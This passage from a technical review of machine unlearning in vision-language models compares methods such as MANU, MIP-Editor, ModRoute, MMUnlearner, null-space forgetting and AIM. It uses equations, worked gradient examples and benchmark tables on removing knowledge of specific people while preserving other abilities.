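| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MLLMU-Bench | multiple choice | 39.2 → 36.0 | 37.7 → 34.5 |
| Ko and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MLLMU-Bench | correct free answers | 84.0 → 46.0 | 83.4 → 45.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, MLLMU-Bench | multiple choice | 68.0 → 49.6 | 69.0 → 61.9 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pruning wasn't selective. The rate of correct answers fell by 38 points for the forgotten people and by 37.7 for everyone else. All the model's answers about the forgotten people were still relevant, so the relevance score didn't reflect the damage.

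LLaVA's results range from no forgetting to nearly complete forgetting. This range may partly depend on how well each starting model had learned the facts. If the multiple-choice questions have four options, a model that scores 39 per cent is not far above guessing, so pruning has little to remove. On ReMem, where the starting model had learned the facts well, MANU removed most of the answers about one person and kept almost everything about the other 19. It also worked on new pictures and reworded questions, where exact matches fell from 92.9 to 23.8 per cent. The results were similar when Lee and colleagues removed two people instead of one.

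But this can't explain every result. On CLEAR, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 72.3 per cent of picture questions about the forgotten people correctly before pruning and 78.7 per cent after. The share of neurons pruned may also have differed between tests, which would matter given how quickly the trade-off worsened in the original experiments.

The later tests also did not consistently find balanced forgetting. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MLLMU-Bench, pruning with MANU lowered accuracy on text questions about the forgotten people by 18.8 points but on picture questions by only 3.2, the reverse of the imbalance it was meant to fix. Accuracy on text questions about retained people also fell by 12.6 points.

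### MIP-Editor scores a path instead of a neuron

Li and colleagues think the underlying mistake is scoring neurons one at a time. A neuron in an early layer may affect an answer only because certain neurons in later layers respond to it, so its own activity is a poor guide to its importance. MIP-Editor looks for a *path* made up of neurons from every MLP layer and scores them together. It finds one path in the backbone using text-only questions and another in the encoder using picture questions.

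For text, MIP-Editor turns all the neurons in the path down to a small fraction of their normal activation and then raises them together in m equal steps. At each step, it measures how sensitive the probability of the correct answer is to every neuron in the path:

path score = Σⱼ aⱼ Σₖ Σₗ ∂p(answer) / ∂aₗ

Here aⱼ is the normal activation of neuron j, k counts the steps from 1 to m, and l runs over the neurons in the path. For the encoder, MIP-Editor uses the log-probability and squares each gradient, as in Fisher information. Li and colleagues chose squared gradients because image features have many dimensions and overlap heavily. Both scores depend on how neurons affect the answer, whereas MANU's score depends only on when they are active.

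MIP-Editor can't try every possible path, so it builds one layer by layer. It tries each neuron in the first layer and keeps the one with the highest score. Then it tries each neuron in the second layer together with the one already chosen, and so on. It never revises an earlier choice, so it may miss the best path overall.

Even this shortcut requires a lot of computation. It takes one forward and backward pass through the model for every candidate neuron at every step, according to the method's published compute analysis. With 20 steps, LLaVA's backbone would need about 7 million passes for a single example, so a practical implementation presumably has to group or approximate them.

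The editing has two stages. MIP-Editor first sets the activations of the chosen neurons to zero and then retrains those neurons, with every other weight frozen. The retraining uses representation misdirection, a method from text-only unlearning that changes the vectors inside the model instead of its answers. Let h(x) be the vector at some layer for an input x, h₀(x) the same vector in the starting model, and u a random direction of length 1. The loss is

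average over F of ‖h(x) − λ‖h₀(x)‖u‖² + γ × average over R of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The first term pushes the vectors for the forgotten people in a meaningless direction, and the second keeps the vectors for retained people where they were. Li and colleagues also describe ordinary training on the retained people's answers.

### Does the path matter, or the retraining?

When MIP-Editor was used to make Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget 5 per cent of the people in MLLMU-Bench, picture accuracy on the forget set fell from 39.2 to 4.8 per cent and text accuracy from 49.6 to 9.6 per cent. Both final scores are probably well below chance, which again suggests that the model avoided the right answers or gave unusable ones. Picture accuracy on retained people rose from 37.7 to 58.2 per cent. Li and colleagues call this a 54 per cent improvement in retaining general knowledge, but a model can't retain knowledge that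 it didn't show before. More likely, retraining taught it more about the people in the retain set. Li and colleagues report no standard test of general visual ability.

LLaVA-1.5-7B changed less. Its accuracy on picture questions fell from 56.8 to 38.4 per cent on the forget set and from 51.6 to 47.2 per cent on the retain set. Its accuracy on text questions fell from 50.4 to 36.8 per cent on the forget set and from 52.6 to 47.3 per cent on the retain set. Forgetting was more balanced across the two kinds of question than in most of the baselines.

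The ablations on Qwen2.5-VL-3B help to separate the effect of the path from the effect of the editing.

| Version | Forget set, picture / text | Retain set, picture / text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.2 / 49.6 | 37.7 / 47.2 |
| Full method | 4.8 / 9.3 | 58.2 / 36.3 |
| Backbone path only | 36.0 / 41.6 | 31.6 / 46.0 |
| Encoder path only | 32.0 / 49.6 | 33.5 / 47.6 |
| Neurons chosen singly by activation | 2.4 / 2.4 | 2.1 / 2.2 |
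| No misdirection | 43.6 / 42.8 | 46.0 / 52.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning instead of misdirection | 46.4 / 34.4 | 42.2 / 31.6 |
| Misdirection on the whole model, no pruning | 8.0 / 12.0 | 14.7 / 11.0 |

Without misdirection, picture accuracy on the forget set was higher than in the starting model, so misdirection caused the forgetting, not switching off the path neurons. Misdirection also worked when it changed the whole model, but the model then lost more of what it was meant to keep. Picture accuracy on retained people was 14.7 per cent when the whole model could change, compared with 58.2 per cent when only the path was retrained.

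Choosing neurons individually by activation destroyed nearly all the model's answers. This result favours paths over a simple activation score, but a fairer comparison would also test MANU's ratio with the same retraining. Unlike MANU, the path score doesn't compare the forget set with the retain set before selecting neurons, so it may select neurons that matter for all questions and rely on retraining to repair the harm.

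In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring neurons in each layer and switched off the rest. When they chose neurons by path, the model's answers began to recover at about 32 neurons per layer and were best at about 512. When they scored neurons individually, the answers approached the same quality only at about 8,000. This supports their claim that paths contain more of the important neurons. But the answers recovered for retained people as well as for those to be forgotten, so the path neurons aren't specific to the people a developer wants to remove.

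The rows for single paths are also puzzling. Editing only the encoder path left text accuracy on the forget set unchanged at 49.6 per cent, as expected. But adding the encoder path to the backbone path lowered it from 41.6 to 9.3 per cent. The encoder's neurons can't have caused this directly. The backbone neurons must have changed differently in the full method, perhaps because they were also trained on pictures. The result may therefore reflect the training data more than the value of finding a separate path for each modality.

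### Weakening a neuron, or choosing a whole layer

Zeroing a neuron removes it for every input, including those about other people. *Knowledge Vector Weakening*, a 2026 paper by Kim, Hwang and colleagues, proposes a gentler intervention that also needs no training. Each neuron in an MLP block contributes a fixed vector to the block's output, multiplied by the neuron's activation:

output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

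According to Ko and colleagues, Knowledge Vector Weakening contrasts the forget set with the retain set and weakens the vectors accordingly. A vector cut to half its length, for example, still makes half its usual contribution to answers about everyone else, but it also makes half its usual contribution to the answer meant to be forgotten. Like MANU, the method needs retain data even though it does no training.

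RAZOR, published in the Findings of CVPR 2026, uses a ratio to select layers rather than individual neurons. This requires computing fewer scores, but each layer contains both neurons that serve the forgotten subject and neurons that serve ordinary vision. RAZOR's low score on Lin and colleagues' yes-or-no questions suggests that choosing layers by a ratio isn't enough if the forgetting step leaves recognition intact.

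### The form of the forgetting data is a separate choice

All these methods choose parameters. A developer also has to choose whether each training example is a picture with a question, a picture alone, or text alone. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this second choice in *Words Before Pixels*, using NPO with a retain term throughout and changing only the mixture of examples.

Most of the results come from VLGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests about images. The text-only version of each example replaced the picture with a one-sentence caption written by a model. In the image-only version, the model had to describe the picture at greater length. The first score below is the percentage of unsafe requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused or answered irrelevantly, so broken answers count as successes. The second is the same percentage for harmless requests, where lower is better,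 and the third is the percentage of harmless requests whose answers matched the reference.

| Forget data | Unsafe requests refused or missed | Harmless requests refused or missed | Harmless answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 28.7 | 10.6 | 66.3 |
| 341 pictures with questions | 32.6 | 19.0 | 65.4 |
| 341 pictures alone | 35.5 | 21.5 | 63.3 |
| 341 text only | 47.6 | 23.5 | 65.2 |
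| 441, mostly pictures with questions | 36.2 | 17.0 | 65.1 |
| 441, mostly pictures alone | 39.4 | 21.1 | 62.5 |
| 441, mostly text | 57.2 | 31.5 | 57.9 |
| 500 pictures with questions + 1,000 text | 97.5 | 35.1 | 54.8 |

Text had the strongest effect even when the number of examples was the same. Among the mixtures of 441 examples, the text-heavy one caused the most forgetting and also did the most damage to the model's handling of harmless requests. The largest mixture in the table increased both effects, but it had over three times as many examples, so the proportion of text alone doesn't explain its higher scores.

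Text-only examples can't change the encoder or the projector, so converting examples to text shifts training towards the backbone. Yao and colleagues give the rank of their LoRA matrices but not which components received them, so it's hard to know how much of the difference came from this shift. Repeating the tests with the encoder and projector frozen would isolate the effect of the data.

### Which examples should become text?

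Yao and colleagues call their routing rule ModRoute. It first gives the model each candidate example with its picture and measures how strongly the loss ℓ depends on the pixels v:

G = (1/n) Σₖ |∂ℓ / ∂vₖ|

where n is the number of pixel values. The examples with the highest G become text, and the rest keep their pictures. A setting γ fixes the share to convert, with the same share for the forget and retain sets. ModRoute repeats the calculation during training because the gradients change as the model does.

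ModRoute replaces the picture with a caption in the examples that depend most on the picture, on the reasoning that these would disturb the visual side most and that a caption usually preserves enough of the harmful content to train on. With half of the VLGuard examples converted, LLaVA refused or missed 97.6 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 49.0 per cent when the same share of examples was chosen at random. The share of harmless requests it refused or missed also rose, to 30.5 per cent with ModRoute and 17.9 per cent with random choice.

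To compare settings, Yao and colleagues combine the three measures:

0.6 × unsafe refused or missed + 0.2 × harmless correct + 0.2 × (1 − harmless refused or missed)

A gain on unsafe requests thus counts three times as much as an equal loss on harmless ones. With half the examples converted, the combined score over five random seeds averaged 0.81 for ModRoute and 0.56 for random choice. With three quarters converted, the averages were 0.82 and 0.69, but the scores for random choice varied so much that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

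The rule for choosing examples seems to matter, though the reason is less certain. Converting the examples with the *lowest* gradients gave 0.66, which supports the explanation. But ranking examples by the Euclidean length of the same gradient, instead of its average absolute value, gave only 0.72, against ModRoute's 0.85 in the same comparison. These two measures of dependence on the picture are so similar that they would usually rank many examples alike, so small changes in the selection may have large effects on training.

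Faces are harder to handle through text, because a caption can describe a woman's hair and clothes without identifying her. Yao and colleagues tried ModRoute on FIUBench, where, before unlearning, LLaVA recalled 90 per cent of the information about the people it was meant to forget.

| Share converted to text | Forget recall | Retain recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 73 |
| A quarter, ModRoute | 30 | 65 |
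| A quarter, random | 52 | 63 |
| Half, ModRoute | 46 | 75 |
| Half, random | 44 | 40 |
| All | 65 | 86 |

Converting a quarter of the examples removed the most, while converting all of them removed little more than using pictures throughout. For the unsafe requests in VLGuard, ModRoute worked best with half or three quarters converted, and converting everything lost most of the gain. To break the link between a face and an address, a developer therefore needs to keep most of the pictures in the forget set, even if text works better for suppressing harmful instructions.

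## How can an update be constrained so that shared representations survive?

Choosing which neurons, layers or examples to train limits the damage from unlearning, but the model usually still uses the chosen weights for people other than the one to be forgotten. A developer can also restrict how those weights change. SineProject applies the same limit to every projector weight, regardless of what that weight does. Three other methods base the restriction on what the model has to keep.

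MMUnlearner (Huo and colleagues) turns off the forgetting loss for weights that matter more to protected knowledge than to the forget set. AIM (Lee and colleagues, August 2026) slows changes to each weight in the vision encoder according to how much the model's knowledge of retained people depends on it. *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) lets the visual side change only in directions that the model barely uses for pictures of retained people. The same group developed Visual Knowledge Distillation (VKD).

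### One step with two weights

A model with only two weights is enough to show how such constraints differ. Suppose the gradient of the forget loss is (3, 1) and the gradient of the retain loss is (1, 2). Unlearning should raise the forget loss and leave the retain loss alone. For a small change Δ in the weights,

rise in a loss ≈ gradient of that loss · Δ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is a first-order estimate, which treats the loss as a straight slope and ignores its curvature.

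Plain gradient ascent moves along the forget gradient, so Δ = (3, 1). The forget loss rises by 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, and the retain loss by 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.

MMUnlearner applies the forgetting loss only to weights for which

(forget gradient)² / (protected gradient)² ≥ β

and Huo and colleagues set β to 1 throughout. The first weight passes, with a ratio of 9/1, and the second fails, with 1/4. That leaves Δ = (3, 0), which raises the forget loss by 9 and the retain loss by 3.

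AIM can update every weight. It divides each entry of the forget gradient by that weight's Fisher value for the retained people. If we use the squared retain gradients, 1 and 4, as the Fisher values, then Δ = (3/1, 1/4) = (3, 0.25). The forget loss rises by 9.25 and the retain loss by 3.5.

Both steps still raise the retain loss, mainly because the first weight matters to both losses. An orthogonal projection avoids this by subtracting the part of the forget gradient that points along the retain gradient:

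Δ = (3, 1) − [(3, 1)·(1, 2) / (1, 2)·(1, 2)] × (1, 2) = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1)

Now the forget loss rises by 5 and the retain loss by 2 − 2 = 0.

| Step | Δ | Rise in forget loss | Rise in retain loss | Retain rise if scaled to a forget rise of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | (3, 1) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Mask | (3, 0) | 9 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Diagonal Fisher | (3, 0.25) | 9.25 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Orthogonal projection | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

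The projected step has to be longer to produce the same amount of forgetting. Once scaled, it is (4, −2), which has length 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the unconstrained step. The first-order estimate becomes less reliable as steps get longer.

Gradient difference with λ = 1 would take the same step as the projection here, but only because of the specific numbers used. In general, its retain term corrects too much or too little.

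The mask and the diagonal Fisher step both use squared gradients, which don't show whether moving a weight would raise or lower the retain loss. If the retain gradient in this example is changed to (1, −2), the squares stay the same, so both methods take the same steps as before. The unconstrained step now raises the retain loss by only 1, because the change in the second weight offsets most of the harm from the first. The mask removes that offset and raises the retain loss by 3, the Fisher step raises it by 2.5, and the projection still raises it by 0. A constraint meant to protect retained knowledge can therefore do more harm than no constraint.

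Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule behind the projection in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*. A small update leaves the loss on every retained example unchanged to first order if and only if it is orthogonal to the gradients of all those examples. They measure orthogonality using the optimiser's scaling of the weights. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step, so a direction that was orthogonal before the rescaling may not be afterwards.

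In practice, the retain gradients come from a small batch, so the projection protects other retained examples only as far as their gradients are similar. Adding the projection to SimNPO, a variant of NPO, improved forgetting by up to 62 per cent and retention by up to 31 per cent on a measure of how easily a model reproduces memorised text. On a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, accuracy fell by only 0.36 per cent. All these experiments used text-only models.

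### What MMUnlearner's mask protects

Huo and colleagues compute the forget gradient from picture questions about the people to be forgotten. The protected gradient comes from text-only questions about those same people and from both kinds of question about the retained people. The mask therefore follows their goal of visual-only removal. They calculate it once, from the starting model, and then train with

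−(mask × forget loss) + retain loss

with the mask acting on the gradient of each weight.

Because the test is a ratio, it doesn't account for how large the two values are. A weight with squared gradients of 100 for the forget set and 99 for the protected set passes, although changing it would badly disturb protected answers. Dividing the update by Fisher values would make that weight change much less.

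The published formula also squares the gradient of the whole protected dataset's loss instead of averaging the squares for individual examples. If questions about one retained person give a weight a gradient of +5 and questions about another give it −5, the average gradient is 0, so the weight looks unimportant. Averaging the squares would give 25. The code may handle this differently, for example by squaring the gradient of each batch.

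The table shows percentage accuracy on MLLMU-Bench with Qwen2-VL-7B. All the methods used the same learning rate and number of training epochs.

| Method | Forget set, picture / text | Retain set, picture / text | Celebrities, picture / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.2 / 55.0 | 56.0 / 58.6 | 77.3 / 77.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 50.4 / 46.7 | 51.5 / 57.6 | 74.4 / 77.8 |
| Gradient difference | 54.4 / 52.8 | 38.8 / 54.4 | 74.5 / 77.0 |
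| KL minimisation | 45.6 / 45.3 | 35.9 / 55.6 | 74.8 / 77.1 |
| NPO | 49.6 / 50.4 | 49.5 / 53.3 | 75.2 / 78.3 |
| MMUnlearner | 44.0 / 54.4 | 56.0 / 55.7 | 75.3 / 77.3 |

MMUnlearner and KL minimisation removed similar amounts of picture-based knowledge, but MMUnlearner preserved 20 points more performance on pictures of retained people. It also preserved nearly all the text answers about the forgotten people. On LLaVA, it preserved those text answers less well, even though they were in the protected set.

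The mask alone doesn't explain why MMUnlearner forgets more than gradient difference. In a single step, a mask can only reduce the rise in the forget loss, as it did from 10 to 9 in the example, so any advantage must build up over many steps. Huo and colleagues argue that the forget and retain losses conflict and make training unstable.

On CLEAR, MMUnlearner lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the forget set from 67.0 to 50.0 per cent without reducing accuracy on the retain set. But Huo and colleagues don't treat their CLEAR results as decisive. The benchmark's generated portraits of a single person don't always look like the same person, and small changes in the training settings could reduce every score to zero.

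Huo and colleagues also tried forgetting 10 and 15 per cent of the people in MLLMU-Bench. As the share grew, accuracy on picture questions about everyone else fell, but MMUnlearner's text scores improved. They suggest that the larger protected set made the mask better at keeping textual knowledge.

### Projecting on features instead of gradients

The null-space method also finds harmless directions, but it uses the vectors that enter each layer instead of gradients. A layer with weights W turns a feature vector x into Wx. If an update ΔW satisfies ΔW x = 0 for every feature vector x of the retained pictures, the layer's output for those pictures stays the same.

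Suppose a retained picture sends the features (1, 2) into a layer and a forgotten picture sends (3, 1). One row of the layer's weights may change only by b × (2, −1), where b is any number, if the output for the retained picture is to stay the same. This update changes the retained picture's output by b(2 − 2) = 0 and the forgotten picture's output by b(6 − 1) = 5b.

Here b can be large. If the retained features lie exactly in the protected space, the layer's output for them never changes, so the next layer receives the same input as before and the same argument applies to it. Unlike the gradient projection, this doesn't require small steps, and it holds for any optimiser.

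Wang and colleagues build this constraint into LoRA's two added matrices, M and N. They run the pictures of retained people through the starting model and compute, for each layer of the visual side,

C = (1/n) Σ x xᵀ

where the sum runs over all n feature vectors. The eigenvectors of C are directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly retained pictures use that direction. Wang and colleagues take the directions with the smallest eigenvalues as the rows of N, freeze N and train only M. For a retained picture, Nx is then close to zero, and so is the change MNx.

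The chosen eigenvalues are unlikely to be exactly zero. The 475 retained portraits in MLLMU-Bench give each layer of LLaVA's encoder more than 270,000 vectors, typically with 1,024 entries each, so there is unlikely to be a direction in which none of them has any component. The average squared length of Nx equals the sum of the chosen eigenvalues, and a large M magnifies Nx. The forgotten pictures are portraits too, so they may also have only small components in these directions, in which case M would have to grow large to have any effect on them.

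The loss that trains M has several parts. Let u be the average feature vector for a forgotten portrait, r the same vector in the starting model, and k any of the stored vectors from earlier training steps. With s for cosine similarity divided by a constant, the first part is

push = −log[ Σₖ exp s(u, k) / (exp s(u, r) + Σₖ exp s(u, k)) ]

This falls as u becomes less similar to its old value than to the stored vectors. A second part, the pull, draws u towards the average features of the retained people, so that it doesn't drift to values the backbone can't use. A third part keeps the features of retained pictures near their old values, and a fourth trains the model to answer questions about those pictures.

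### Protecting people whose pictures are no longer available

MMUnlearner and the null-space method both need examples of retained people when a deletion request arrives. AIM needs only pictures of the people to be forgotten, a list of attributes such as name and occupation, and a set of numbers saved when fine-tuning ended.

Those numbers are Fisher values for the vision encoder. AIM uses them to estimate how far an update Δ would move the encoder's output for retained portraits:

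squared change in features ≈ Δᵀ F Δ

Let g be the gradient of the loss that makes the encoder forget. AIM looks for the step that reduces this loss most while keeping the change in retained features below a limit ε:

minimise g · Δ, subject to Δᵀ F Δ ≤ ε

Setting the derivative of g · Δ + μ(ΔᵀFΔ − ε) to zero gives g + 2μFΔ = 0, and therefore

Δ = −η F⁻¹ g

where the learning rate η absorbs the constant 1/(2μ). The minus sign appears because AIM's forgetting loss is one to lower, unlike the loss in the two-weight example, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Its Fisher values also measure changes in the encoder's features instead of in the answers, so they require no questions about the retained people.

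The Fisher matrix for a set of people is a sum over individuals, which is how AIM manages without the retained pictures. Lee and colleagues save the total for everyone, compute the part belonging to the forgotten people from their pictures and subtract it:

F(retained) = F(everyone) − F(forgotten)

Each person counts equally, however many pictures they have. On ReMem, the result of the subtraction had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with a direct calculation from the retained pictures.

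A full matrix for 300 million weights would have about 90 quadrillion entries, so AIM keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight. This loses a lot of information, because the diagonal records how much each weight matters but not how the weights interact. In the two-weight example, the full matrix is [1, 2; 2, 4]. It has no inverse, but adding a tiny constant to its diagonal makes it invertible and turns the step towards (2, −1), the same direction as the orthogonal projection. The diagonal alone gives a step of (3, 0.25).

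AIM also adds the average Fisher value, m, to every entry, so that nothing is divided by a number near zero. The learning rate is proportional to that same average. If Fᵢ is the Fisher value of weight i, its step becomes an ordinary gradient step multiplied by about

1 / (1 + Fᵢ/m)

A weight that hardly matters for the retained people moves at nearly the full rate, one with the average value moves at half the rate, and one with nine times the average value moves at a tenth. This weakens the protection in the two-weight example, where the retain loss would rise by 4.3 instead of 3.8 when the forget loss rises by 10.

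| | MMUnlearner | Null-space forgetting | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts trained | Encoder and backbone | Encoder and projector | Encoder |
| Basis of the constraint | Squared gradients of answers | Features entering each layer | Sensitivity of the encoder's output |
| What it protects | Text answers about everyone; picture answers about retained people | Each layer's output for retained pictures | The encoder's output for retained pictures |
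| Retained data needed at deletion | Pictures, questions and answers | Pictures, questions and answers | None, but saved Fisher values |

### Why AIM separates identity from perception

Lee and colleagues first examined the hidden state in the backbone's last layer at the final position before the answer. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on MLLMU-Bench and asked the models questions about identity, such as a person's profession, and about perception, such as whether the person wears glasses.

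Identity and perception questions produced hidden states in different regions. The hidden states for identity questions clustered by person, while those for perception questions clustered by the type of question. On a scale where 1 means the clusters match the people exactly and 0 means no relationship, identity questions scored 0.94 in LLaVA's last layer and 0.99 in Qwen's, but only 0.29 in LLaVA's layer 12. The clusters did not form for portraits that the model hadn't seen in fine-tuning.

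Lee and colleagues then trained a pattern of pixel changes, called a visual prompt, that made the model answer "I don't know" to four identity questions. LLaVA refused all the held-out identity questions when the pattern was added to the picture, and Qwen refused 85 per cent. On perception questions, LLaVA refused 10 per cent and Qwen none. But only 63.3 per cent of LLaVA's perception answers kept their meaning, compared with 85.2 per cent of Qwen's, so the pattern also affected answers to questions that weren't about identity.

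AIM turns this experiment into a method. It first learns one pattern T that works for all the pictures to be forgotten. Then it trains the encoder so that the original picture v produces the features that v + T produced before:

minimise average over v of ‖E(v) − E₀(v + T)‖²

where E₀ is the starting encoder. In the first stage, AIM also penalises large patterns and requires T to move the features of every picture in a similar direction. Otherwise the updates for different pictures could cancel out.

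When 10 per cent of the people in MLLMU-Bench were removed, the results depended heavily on the target. Without the penalty on large patterns, LLaVA's accuracy on celebrity pictures fell from 52.3 to 21.4 per cent. Without the shared direction, the model forgot almost nothing. Merging the two stages into one lowered the celebrity score to 19.3 per cent. The published ablations don't include a run without the Fisher division, so they don't show how much protection it adds beyond the target and the small learning rate.

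After unlearning with AIM, the model rarely refuses to answer. When asked about the job of a fictional man named Kenji Tanaka, the model called him Akira Kimura and gave a different occupation. PAVA carries the same risk of false answers.

### The null-space constraint adds a small gain

On MLLMU-Bench with LLaVA, null-space forgetting lowered accuracy on pictures of the forgotten people from 45.8 to 29.6 per cent. Accuracy was almost unchanged for retained people, at 45.0 per cent, and for celebrities, at 47.0 per cent. All three scores are within 0.2 points of VKD's, though Wang and colleagues leave VKD out of their comparison. Null-space forgetting's text scores all match the starting model's, as expected with a frozen backbone, while VKD's do not all match.

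The advantage of null-space forgetting over MMUnlearner is clearer on UMU-Bench. Null-space forgetting reduced accuracy from 76.0 to 44.2 per cent on pictures of the forgotten people, and from 76.3 to 74.4 per cent on pictures of the retained people. MMUnlearner reduced accuracy to 46.0 and 54.4 per cent, respectively.

The apparent advantage of Wang and colleagues' method over MMUnlearner in accuracy on MLLMU-Bench's retained people depends on which paper's numbers we use. With Qwen2-VL, they report 56.0 per cent for their method and 47.4 for MMUnlearner, but Huo and colleagues had reported 56.0 for MMUnlearner too. If that earlier figure is right, the two methods tie on this measure. Both papers give the same MMUnlearner scores for the forgotten people, so a single different run doesn't explain the difference well.

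The ablations on LLaVA build up the method one part at a time. All figures are accuracy on picture questions in per cent.

| Version | Forget set | Retain set | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.8 | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| Push only | 26.4 | 31.5 | 40.6 |
| + pull towards retained people | 28.3 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| + matching of retained features | 29.6 | 40.7 | 42.8 |
| + ordinary training on retained people | 32.2 | 43.2 | 45.6 |
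| + random frozen directions | 32.4 | 43.6 | 44.8 |
| + null-space directions instead | 29.6 | 45.0 | 47.0 |

Frozen random directions made little difference, so the gain in the last row seems to come from choosing directions that retained pictures barely use. The loss terms raised accuracy on retained people by 11.7 points over the push alone, and the null-space constraint added only 1.8 more. Nobody has published a run that uses the constraint and the push without the loss terms, which would show whether the constraint can replace them.

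Wang and colleagues also claim that the contrastive push works better than simply maximising the distance between old and new features. But their row for the simpler loss has the same six scores as gradient difference on the whole model. Those include changed text scores, which a frozen backbone would prevent, so the row probably doesn't show results for the simpler loss.

Training only the projector left 34.8 per cent accuracy on the forget set and 42.1 per cent on the retain set, worse on both than training the full visual side. Training the backbone as well improved forgetting by just 0.9 points and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on retained pictures and 3.5 points on text questions about the forgotten people.

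### AIM forgets less but keeps more of what the model sees

Lee and colleagues tested AIM and MMUnlearner with the same starting models. The results below are for removing 5 per cent of the people.

| Test (per cent) | Starting model | MMUnlearner | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MLLMU-Bench: forgotten people | 39.2 | 29.6 | 35.2 |
| LLaVA, MLLMU-Bench: retained people | 39.0 | 38.5 | 38.1 |
| LLaVA, ReMem: forgotten person | 93.3 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
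| LLaVA, ReMem: same person, new pictures and wording | 92.9 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| LLaVA, ReMem: retained people | 100 | 96.1 | 76.7 |
| LLaVA, perception answers that match the starting model's | – | 33.3 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA, everyday visual questions (VQAv2) | 67.6 | 30.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, MLLMU-Bench: forgotten people | 68.0 | 48.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, MLLMU-Bench: retained people | 69.0 | 60.0 | 66.4 |
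| Qwen3-VL, everyday visual questions (VQAv2) | 74.1 | 49.2 | 73.4 |

AIM causes modest forgetting. On MLLMU-Bench, it lowered LLaVA's score from 39.2 to 35.2 per cent, a loss of five answers out of 125, and the starting score was already close to guessing. On ReMem, AIM removed two thirds of the answers, but more of them survived on new pictures of the same person. Small changes to a picture can also weaken AIM's effect. When Lee and colleagues blurred the portraits in MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA's word overlap with the forgotten answers rose from 49.5 to 54.2, closer to the starting model's 60.2.

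AIM removes less about each person as the number of people to forget grows. In Qwen3-VL, accuracy on the forget set fell by 14.4 points when the set contained 5 per cent of the people, by 8.8 points at 10 per cent and by 4.0 points at 15 per cent.

The perception test is more relevant to general visual ability. Its questions cover visible details in the forgotten people's portraits, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether each answer means the same as before. AIM's 82.7 per cent on this test was also well above NPO's 66.2. MMUnlearner did badly here and on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about everyday pictures, although Huo and colleagues had found almost no loss on celebrity pictures. Its VQAv2 accuracy fell from 67.6 to 30.1 per cent, a loss users would notice whatever the cause. Part of that fall could come from a change in how the model phrases short answers, since MMUnlearner trains the backbone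 on questions about invented people. AIM also forgot less than MMUnlearner in these runs, so the two weren't compared at equal forgetting.

AIM has an advantage over other methods that work without retained data. On ReMem, with 10 per cent of the people to forget, the model still answered 78.8 per cent of questions about retained people after AIM, but less than 5 per cent after gradient ascent or NPO. With MMUnlearner, which uses retained data, the figure was only 22.1 per cent in that test, though it was 96.1 per cent in the smaller deletion and 81.9 per cent in a larger one. MMUnlearner's constraint seems to leave it very sensitive to the training run.

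### Where the protection runs out

A first-order guarantee applies only to the next small step. Suppose x and y are the changes in the two weights since unlearning began, and the retain loss has risen by

x + 2y + (x² + y²)/2

At the start its gradient is (1, 2), as before. Ten steps of (0.2, −0.1) follow the direction that was initially safe, but the curved term still raises the loss by 2.5. If we recompute the projection before each step, the total rise is at most 0.25. But this requires retained data throughout training, and MMUnlearner and AIM calculate their constraints only once.

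AIM's measurements suggest that its constraint becomes out of date during unlearning. The cosine similarity between the retained people's Fisher values before and after unlearning ranged from 0.67 to 0.79. This is a change in direction of 38 to 48 degrees, which Lee and colleagues call modest, although the method depends on the values hardly changing. The limit on damage also applies to each step separately, so the damage from many permitted steps can add up.

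Feature projection doesn't require small steps, but it protects only features like those of the retained pictures. In the earlier layer, the weights may change by b × (2, −1). If a street scene gives that layer the features (2, 1), the output changes by 3b, because the retained pictures included nothing like a street scene.

Something like this may have happened in Wang and colleagues' larger deletions. LLaVA scored 47.0 per cent on celebrity pictures after their method removed 5 per cent of the people in MLLMU-Bench, 39.8 per cent after it removed 10 per cent, and 33.2 per cent after it removed 15 per cent. They don't give the starting model's scores for the larger deletions, though the celebrity questions should be the same. On UMU-Bench, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on celebrity pictures fell from 48.0 to 36.1 per cent. The baselines did no better in those tests, but a constraint built from portraits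 of invented people doesn't guarantee protection for other images. Huo and colleagues gave a similar reason for the harm from training the encoder alone.

Adding varied everyday pictures to the protected set should help preserve shared representations, but each new kind of picture uses more directions in feature space, which leaves fewer for forgetting.

AIM has the same problem, and it is harder to fix because AIM's Fisher values cover only the people in the fine-tuning data. When AIM removed 10 per cent of the people instead of 5, LLaVA's VQAv2 score fell to 60.9. Someone also has to compute and save the Fisher values while the training pictures are still available. They would take only about 1.2 gigabytes for LLaVA's encoder at four bytes per weight, but a developer who receives a model without them can't recreate them from the pictures in a deletion request.

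Repeated deletion requests test all these assumptions at once. Wang and colleagues keep N fixed and continue training the same M for each new request. In their test with five batches of 15 people, accuracy on retained people fell more slowly than with MMUnlearner or MANU, and the earlier deletions mostly lasted. But N protects only the retained people, so the constraint doesn't stop a later update from undoing an earlier deletion. Lee and colleagues ran two more rounds after an initial deletion on ReMem. After the second of these, the model still answered half the questions about the people to be forgotten and 71.8 per cent of those about everyone else.

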